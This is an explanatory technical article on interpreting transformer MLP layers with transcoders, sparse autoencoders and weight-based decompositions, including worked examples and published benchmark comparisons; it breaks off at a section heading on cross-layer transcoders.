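# Transcoders and weight-based decomposition for interpreting transformer MLP layers

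## What an MLP layer does and why it is hard to interpret

Transcoders and weight-based decompositions are methods for breaking a language model's MLP layers into pieces small enough for a person to understand. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next token. MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters, the numbers learned during training. Early interpretability work on transformers made much less progress in understanding MLP layers than attention layers.

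### Blocks, layers and neurons

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. A stack of blocks updates that vector. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both read the residual stream, compute something from it and add the result back. With $h$ for the vector that enters a block:

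$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. (The formulas here leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each layer reads it.)

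In the standard transformer design, MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, 2020). If the residual stream has $d$ entries, attention uses four matrices of about $d \times d$, or $4d^2$ parameters, while the MLP layer usually has $4d$ hidden units and two matrices of $4d \times d$, or $8d^2$ parameters. The share can be higher in newer models. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in October 2026, has 52 blocks, each with three MLP matrices of 6656 × 19,968 (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). These matrices hold 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion parameters in the blocks, or about 82%.

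A plain MLP layer applies a linear map, then a nonlinearity, then a second linear map:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

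Each entry of the hidden vector is a neuron. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, here $r_i$, is the direction the neuron reads, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, here $w_i$, is the direction it writes. The whole layer is then a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(r_i \cdot x + b_i)\, w_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

A neuron measures how far $x$ points along its read direction, passes that number through the nonlinearity, multiplies its write direction by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues think of the read directions as the keys of a memory and the write directions as its values. In their experiments, the keys correlated with patterns in the training text, and the values made particular next tokens more likely.

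Two neurons are enough to show why an MLP layer is hard to interpret. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the nonlinearity is ReLU. Neuron A has input weights $(1, 1)$, a bias of $-1.5$ and output weights $(0, 4)$. Neuron B has input weights $(1, -2)$, no bias and output weights $(3, 0)$.

| Input $x$ | A before and after ReLU | B before and after ReLU | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
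| (1, 0) | −0.5 → 0 | 1 → 1 | (3, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 → 0 | −2 → 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 → 0.5 | −1 → 0 | (0, 2) |

The third input is the sum of the first two, but its output is very different from the sum of their outputs, because the effect of the first coordinate depends on the second. This can't happen in a linear layer, which can be described completely by listing what each input coordinate contributes to the output.

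Most current models use a gated version of the layer, in which two linear maps of the input multiply each other before the output map. Noam Shazeer introduced the most common form, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Gated layers have largely replaced plain ones in language models, according to *Prox* (2026). *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls SwiGLU standard in ordinary models and in mixture-of-experts models, which have many MLPs in a layer and send each token to a few of them.

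A gated neuron has two read directions and one write direction. It can subtract its write direction from the residual stream as well as add it, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) emphasizes. Suppose a neuron's gate reads $(1, 1)$ and its other input reads $(1, -2)$. On the input $(1, 0)$, its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) \times 1 \approx 0.73$, so it adds the write direction. On $(1, 1)$, its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \times (-1) \approx -1.76$, so it subtracts the write direction.

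### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, the sum over neurons would already be most of an explanation. There was some reason to hope for this, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions in the hidden space. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. But Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they struggled to form hypotheses about neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

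A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. An attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 gives a rough indication of how common such neurons are. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some neurons may have scored poorly because GPT-4 explained them badly, so this figure is better read as a lower bound on the number of neurons with simple explanations.

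The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so the features have to overlap. A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token belongs to a surname". The literature also uses "feature" for the units that interpretability tools learn, which are meant to match those properties, and later sections nearly always use this second meaning. Polysemanticity can be observed in a neuron, while superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

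In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rarely active, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

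In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is active with strength 1, its neighbours' directions each register 0.31. A bias of $-0.31$ followed by a ReLU removes this false signal, called interference, and leaves the true feature at 0.69. But when two non-neighbouring features are active together, the direction of the absent feature between them registers 0.62, while the directions of the two active features register only 0.19 each. After the bias and the ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero output. Superposition is therefore useful only when such coincidences are rare. It also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions were two neurons, the first would respond positively to three of the five features.

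That was a toy example with features the experimenters made up. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a test closer to real language, using a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers had 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 could be active at a token, and these neurons were mostly easy to interpret. They then trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of those layers. Each sparse neuron had 80% of its weight concentrated on about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron had 80% of its weight spread across about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including promoting words for body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

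The experiment shows that compressing a sparse layer produces neurons like those researchers find in ordinary models. But because the wide layer was built into the experiment, the result can't show that an ordinary model's MLP layer is a compressed version of some wider, cleaner one. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

### Sparse autoencoders and the gap they leave

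If features overlap, a natural response is to look for their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The dictionary has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and limits activity in $f$, either by penalising it or by setting all but the largest $K$ entries to zero. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and many features have a recognisable meaning.

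An SAE gives a list of what is present in a vector. It leaves open how the MLP layer produced that vector. Suppose that one SAE, at the layer's input, has a feature with direction $u$, and that another, at its output, has a feature that reads direction $v$. For a small change in the first, the effect on what the second reads is

$$v \cdot J(x)\,u = \sum_i (v \cdot w_i)\;\sigma'(r_i \cdot x + b_i)\;(r_i \cdot u)$$

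where $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs at the point $x$. The first and last factors are fixed numbers. The middle one, the slope of the nonlinearity, depends on the entire input. With ReLU it is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. In the two-neuron example the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-6\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ at } (1,0), \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&4\end{pmatrix} \text{ at } (1,1),$$

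and all zeros at $(0,1)$. Three inputs give three different accounts of how the coordinates are connected. A real layer has thousands of such switches, and an SAE feature typically spreads over a great many of them.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with an example about surnames. Suppose a researcher finds that, on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP layer activates some feature after it. That prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are other prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't. An average over many prompts doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one of them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly complain that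 dictionaries of this kind describe which features are present but not how they form.

### Activation-based and weight-based methods

Methods for interpreting MLP layers differ in the kind of parts they use. Activation-based methods fit new functions or dictionaries to the activations a model produces on data. These methods include SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders are wide, sparsely active networks trained to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. Weight-based methods use parts of the model's own weights. Parameter decomposition, for instance, splits the weight matrices into simple pieces that sum to the originals.

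Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a substitute for an MLP layer is hard to relate back to the layer's parameters if it has a different functional form. In their view, this makes it hard to edit those parameters predictably or to foresee what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

The label "weight-based" describes the parts a method finds, and many weight-based methods still use data to find them. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, need inputs because they look for pieces of the weights that can be removed on a given input without harm. Other methods, such as the decompositions of Pearce and colleagues, can run on the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues call their circuit analysis "weights-based" because they read connections off the transcoders' weights, but it counts here as activation-based because a transcoder's weights are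 new ones fitted to activations.

### How researchers measure a decomposition

Reconstruction error compares a substitute's output $\hat{y}$ with the layer's true output $y$ over many tokens. Researchers usually state it as the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average output. Zero is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than giving the average every time. The measure treats errors in all directions alike, although the rest of the model may ignore some and depend heavily on others.

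For that reason researchers also insert the substitute into the model and see how far the predictions suffer. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the substitute lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The KL divergence compares the entire output distribution $p$ of the original model with the distribution $q$ after the swap:

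$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence rises even when a substitute only moves probability from one wrong token to another, which doesn't change the loss.

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of parts active at one token position. A lower L0 means fewer parts to examine, but comparing two methods by L0 is fair only if their parts are similar in size and complexity.

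We can also compare a substitute's Jacobian with the layer's. Two functions can give the same output at a point but have different derivatives there, so their outputs can differ after a small change to the input. If a substitute matches both the layer's output and its Jacobian, the two respond to small changes in nearly the same way, which is some evidence that the substitute depends on its input as the layer does.

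### Four positions

Dunefsky and colleagues, and later a group at Anthropic, replace the MLP layer with a transcoder and trace the computation through it. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's own weights into parts that sum to the original weights. Pearce and colleagues change the architecture, removing the nonlinearity inside the gate so that linear algebra can decompose the layer's weights directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the existing neurons work well enough as parts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues for this view.

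## Transcoders: replacing an MLP layer with a wider, sparser one

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer using many more hidden units than the layer has neurons, with only a few of them active at any token. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for three small language models and worked out how to trace a computation through them. Ge, Zhu and colleagues independently developed much the same method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Other researchers had suggested the idea earlier, under names such as "MLP stretchers", without exploring it in detail.

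A transcoder decomposes the function that maps the layer's inputs to its outputs, rather than the layer's activation vectors alone or its weight matrices. Training a transcoder requires only pairs of inputs and outputs from the layer, so the layer's weights affect training only through those outputs.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an input $x$ to the MLP layer, a transcoder computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

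Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is that feature's encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active the feature is. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which the transcoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder has the same formula as a plain MLP layer, with features in place of neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 transcoder features per residual stream dimension. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each transcoder has 24,576 features, compared with 3,072 neurons in the MLP layer it replaces.

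The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error against the layer's true output. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which leaves most features at zero on any given token. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. An SAE has the same loss, except that its first term compares the output with the SAE's own input. For models of this size, training on 60 million tokens of web text took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU.

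Ge and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity makes the original MLP hard to interpret because it acts on neurons, and a meaningful direction in the input usually involves a great many of them. A transcoder also has a nonlinearity, but it acts on features. If those features are interpretable, a ReLU switching on just means that some recognisable property is present.

### Connections that do not depend on the input

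The main argument for transcoders is that they separate how strongly two features are connected from how active they are on a particular input. To see how, take feature $j$ in the transcoder of some later layer, with encoder vector $e'_j$ and bias $b'_j$. Its activation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e'_j \cdot h + b'_j)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream just before that layer. Suppose the feature is active, so that the ReLU has no effect. The residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written, so $e'_j \cdot h$ is also a sum, with one term for each earlier part. The term for an earlier MLP layer with input $x$ is $e'_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. If the transcoder for that layer is accurate, we can substitute it:

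$$e'_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; e'_j \cdot \mathrm{TC}(x) \;=\; \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e'_j) \;+\; e'_j \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

The contribution of earlier feature $i$ to later feature $j$ is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e'_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The connection between two transcoder features is a single dot product, which we can calculate once for all inputs, whereas the connection between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer changes with the input.

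Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and that an earlier transcoder has a feature for Polish surnames with decoder vector $(2, 1)$, one for English surnames with $(1, 2)$ and one for verbs with $(-1, 1)$. A later feature has encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$ and a bias of $-1$. The three connections are

$$(2,1)\cdot(1,0.5) = 2.5, \qquad (1,2)\cdot(1,0.5) = 2, \qquad (-1,1)\cdot(1,0.5) = -0.5$$

If nothing else writes to the residual stream, the later feature behaves as follows on three inputs:

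| Polish | English | Verb | Sum of contributions | After bias | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The fixed connections show that English surnames activate the later feature almost as strongly as Polish ones, and that a strong verb feature can keep it off even when a Polish surname is present. An SAE couldn't settle either of these questions about surnames from one prompt. Someone who saw only the first input might conclude that the feature detects Polish surnames.

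Ge and colleagues call this property "edge invariance". If an earlier feature was the main cause of a later feature activating on one input, they expect it to activate the later feature on other inputs too, unless a feature with a negative connection to the later one is also active. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the only circuit analysis of MLP layers that "cleanly disentangles input-invariant information from input-dependent information".

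The derivation requires the later feature to be active. It also requires an accurate transcoder, because any error in the transcoder is missing from the list of contributions. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the input, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat this amount as a constant for each input. A large dot product doesn't show that the model ever uses the connection. The two features might never be active together, or the connection might be an interference weight, a by-product of overlapping directions.

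### Tracing a computation through the model

The same dot product connects features to tokens. A feature's de-embedding is the list of dot products between its encoder vector and every token's embedding, the vector the model starts with for that token. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without running the model on any text, we can guess that the feature detects Eastern European surnames.

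Information can also reach a feature from other token positions, through attention. An attention head takes a weighted sum over earlier positions and passes the vector at each one through a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$. If the head gives position $s$ the weight $a_s$, the contribution of that position to later feature $j$ is

$$a_s\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top}e'_j\big)\cdot h_s$$

where $h_s$ is the vector the head reads at position $s$. The part in brackets is again fixed, and works like a new encoder vector for the earlier position. Dunefsky and colleagues take the weights $a_s$ as given. Their method can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Ge and colleagues go further by also splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

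To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature on one token. They calculate how much every earlier feature and attention head contributes to it, keep the largest few contributors, and repeat this for each of those. They then merge the resulting paths into a graph. Ge and colleagues find a circuit in a single backward pass, and drop any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold as soon as the pass reaches it, so that it doesn't add to the calculated importance of earlier features.

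One of their examples in GPT-2 small is a feature that is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature from the first MLP layer is its main cause, acting mostly through one attention head, and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it. In a text with nested brackets, the opening-bracket feature contributed 104% of the activation after the first bracket and 103% inside the inner pair. After the inner pair closed, it contributed 314%, because the closing-bracket feature was cancelling much of its effect.

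### The 2024 tests

Dunefsky and colleagues first had to show that transcoders were no worse than SAEs, the standard tool. They trained both with a range of sparsity penalties on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP layer's output from the output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the layer's input. They then inserted each one into its model and measured the cross-entropy loss on 3.2 million tokens. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to grow with model size. But they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, which may have favoured transcoders somewhat.

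One comparison of interpretability used 50 random features from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the input to the same MLP layer. The transcoder had an L0 of 44 and a loss of 3.35, close to the SAE's 48 and 3.36. A rater looked at the text that most strongly activated each feature, without knowing which method the feature came from.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
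| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but responds to one token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The features counted in the last row are also counted in the first row. With samples this small, the difference between 41 and 38 is not meaningful. The difference in the last row is larger and suggests that more of the transcoder's features depended on context.

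In a harder test, the researchers used blind case studies to see whether the connections are good enough to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. They picked nine features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They could look at activations, connections and de-embeddings, but not at the tokens of any prompt. In seven of the nine cases, they also didn't let themselves see which first-layer features were active, because those features nearly reveal the tokens.

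In one case, the feature was strongly active on token 37 of a prompt. Tracing back from there led to features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Token 36 contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966, token 35 through a feature connected to surnames, and token 31 through one for opening parentheses. The researchers guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text, and the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

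The researchers counted five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the successes, they correctly predicted that a feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature detected phrases like "with a total estimated", but it responded to a broader kind of context. In the other, they guessed "biology" as a subject of study, but the feature also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. So the connections often give roughly the right idea of what a feature detects, and the errors tend to concern how broad the feature is. However, the researchers judged their own guesses, and nine features are too few for a reliable success rate.

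Two of the cases show that transcoders can lose accuracy when several are used together. On a short citation, the semicolon feature's activation fell from 12.5 to 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers. Another feature responded to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in the earlier layers, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0. Each transcoder may approximate its own layer well, but a circuit runs through several of them, and their errors can add up or remove a distinction that the model makes.

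**The greater-than circuit.** Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied how it does this, and had found that the eleventh MLP layer, numbered 10, is important. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799. They scored it by the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others:

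$$\sum_{y'>y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y'\le y} p_{y'}$$

They ranked that layer's transcoder features by how much their activations varied over the prompts, and ranked its neurons the same way. Then they kept only the top $k$ features or neurons and set the rest to zero. For $k$ below 24, keeping features gave a better score than keeping the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

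Each of the three features that varied most was active for starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of the years after it. The fixed connections were consistent with this role. The first-layer features most strongly connected to these three had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are such numbers.

The score dropped sharply at the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years equally and so didn't help the task. Removing it improved the score, but the transcoder still never reached the full performance of the original layer. The result is good evidence that transcoders can give a shorter description than neurons, but it covers one layer and one task, and neurons do better when researchers select and measure them differently.

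### TopK, JumpReLU and skip connections

The penalty in the original loss is meant to turn off unnecessary features, but it also makes the necessary ones too weak. Suppose one feature with a decoder vector of length 1 should have activation $a$. Training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is $z = a - \lambda/2$.

Later transcoders mostly avoid this by changing the nonlinearity. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero, so there is no penalty to tune. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. For activations of 3, 1.2 and 0.4, TopK with $K = 2$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both keep the 3 and the 1.2. On another token, TopK would still keep two features, but JumpReLU might keep ten or none. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a version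 of TopK that divides the active features among the model's layers as needed.

The factored formula still holds for active features under either rule. But with TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' inputs as well as its own, which makes it harder to predict from the fixed connections.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger change. They added a linear map from the input directly to the output, and called the result a skip transcoder:

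$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

A transcoder is a linear map as long as the same features stay active. With 32 active features, its rank (the number of independent directions in which its output can change) is at most 32. A ReLU MLP layer is also linear as long as the same neurons stay active, but its rank can be in the hundreds. A plain transcoder therefore has to use some of its features to imitate the linear part of the layer, which the skip connection handles instead.

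"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" compares SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders, all trained on 8 billion tokens to predict the same MLP outputs. It scores interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. In a test called fuzzing, a model then judges from the description whether highlighted tokens in new text really activated the feature. Random guessing would score 50%.

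| Model | K | Fuzzing score (%): SAE | Plain | Skip | Increase in loss (%): SAE | Plain | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

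Both kinds of transcoder had much more interpretable features than SAEs. Descriptions of their features also remained more accurate for weak activations, where a feature is more likely to respond to something unrelated. But the plain transcoders damaged the model's predictions slightly more than the SAEs did, which doesn't match the 2024 result. Training noise may explain part of this, because the plain transcoder did more damage when it was allowed twice as many active features. Skip transcoders did best on both measures in every model. Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and use transcoders, preferably with a skip connection.

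Transcoders were no better than SAEs at avoiding feature absorption, which happens when a specific feature, such as one for the token "lion", keeps a general one, such as "starts with L", from activating where it should. The skip connection also leaves part of the layer's computation out of the features. That part goes through $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix whose interpretation Paulo and colleagues left to future work, so some of the gain in accuracy comes from computation that the features don't explain.

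Skip transcoders have nevertheless become a standard tool. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. The models range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the transcoders have JumpReLU activations and skip connections (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Training included an additional penalty on features that are active very often and a loss designed to reduce absorption (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). For two of the smaller models, the release also includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers as well.

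Plain ReLU transcoders are also still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses a set with 163,840 features per layer to study the Qwen-3 models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats SAEs and transcoders as the two dominant kinds of interpretable substitute. How much transcoders add to the model's own neurons is disputed, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

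### A test with known neurons

All of these comparisons measure whether a transcoder gives the right output and whether people or models can describe its features, but not whether the features are the right ones, because nobody knows what the right features are in an ordinary language model. Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse five-layer model to get around this. Only 8 neurons in each of its MLP layers are active at a token, so a layer's output is always a sum of 8 known vectors, which an ideal method would find.

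They trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, as many as the layer has neurons, and 8 active at a time. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. For each neuron's true output vector, they then found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These highest similarities averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

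This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task: it receives the vector it has to rebuild, while the transcoder must predict that vector from the layer's input. The SAE could also have represented the true answer exactly, since every output was a sum of 8 vectors from a fixed set of 8,192. Korznikov and colleagues think that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are merely convenient for rebuilding the output, and that requiring a transcoder to reproduce the layer's behaviour rules out many of these directions.

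The transcoder may have had an advantage because it had exactly the same form as the layer. The researchers partly addressed this by changing the number of active features to 4 or 16 and by trying two other sparsity rules, with three training runs each.

| Setting | Error: transcoder | Error: SAE | Similarity: transcoder | Similarity: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
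| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder performed best in every comparison. However, all these versions are wide, sparse, one-layer networks, like the layer they imitate, so the result may not carry over to ordinary dense MLP layers.

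A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45°. For the vectors that the neurons read, the transcoder's average was only 0.564, or about 56°. Many of its features were therefore still some way from the true ones, even under nearly ideal conditions and with an error of 1%. So a transcoder can match a layer's outputs very well and still compute them differently.

### What transcoders leave dense

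A transcoder's loss makes its hidden activations sparse, but it doesn't keep most of the connections between features near zero. In GPT-2 small, transcoders for two layers, with 24,576 features each, have about 604 million connections between them. Circuits on a single prompt stay manageable only because few features are active at a time, but a full list of everything that could activate a feature would be very long.

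Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, try to make the connections sparse as well. They keep the original MLP layer and train two SAEs together, one on its input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Each SAE has $k$ active features at a token. Going from the input features through the MLP layer to the output features gives a function, and the training loss includes a penalty on that function's Jacobian $J$:

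$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert J_{ij}\rvert$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $J_{ij}$ is how much output feature $i$ changes for a small change in input feature $j$. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian would have a billion entries for every token. But only active features matter, so with $k = 32$ there are 1,024 entries to calculate. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

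In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large connections, while the model's loss got only slightly worse and the features stayed about as interpretable as before. Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with its weights reset to random values. Its connections were much less sparse, which suggests that the method picks up structure learned in training.

A Jacobian describes only small changes, so the researchers also tested a large one by subtracting 1 from an input feature, when a typical activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. This makes the connections more trustworthy on a given input, but they can still differ between inputs.

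Farnik and colleagues think the two methods answer different questions, and say they know of no meaningful way to compare them quantitatively. A transcoder feature shows that the MLP layer does something related to a concept, while a Jacobian SAE shows which few input features produced a given output feature. The connections a Jacobian SAE finds are in the model's real MLP layer, but they can change from one input to the next. A transcoder's connections are the same for every input, but they describe the transcoder rather than the MLP layer it replaces. Jacobian SAEs are also less developed. They handle one layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues implemented them only for plain MLP layers, although they expected that extending them to gated ones would be fairly easy.

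## Cross-layer transcoders and the circuits traced with them

When researchers trace a circuit with ordinary transcoders, a concept that persists through many layers appears as a chain of nearly identical features, one per layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The group also expanded the circuit-tracing procedure of Dunefsky and colleagues, and other researchers have since applied the expanded version to open models.

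### Why writing to later layers shortens a circuit

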